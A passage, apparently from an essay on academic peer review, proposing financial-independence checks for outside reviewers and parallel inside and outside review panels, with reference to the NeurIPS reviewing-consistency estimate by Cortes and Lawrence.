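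Cremer's experience suggests that outsiders also need financial independence. An economist trained outside the movement but paid by its main funder may have the same reasons as insiders to avoid upsetting that funder. Editors could ask reviewers about their funding as well as their recent co-authors.

A journal could test whether outside reviewers make a difference by sending some papers to two panels, one from inside the field and one from outside it. If the outside panel repeatedly objected to an assumption that the inside panel never mentioned, the editors could invite both sides to debate it in print. Reliable acceptance statistics would take much longer. A new journal may need years to receive 166 papers, and even with that many, Cortes and Lawrence could only estimate that a second NeurIPS committee would have accepted between 38% and 64% of the papers the first one accepted.
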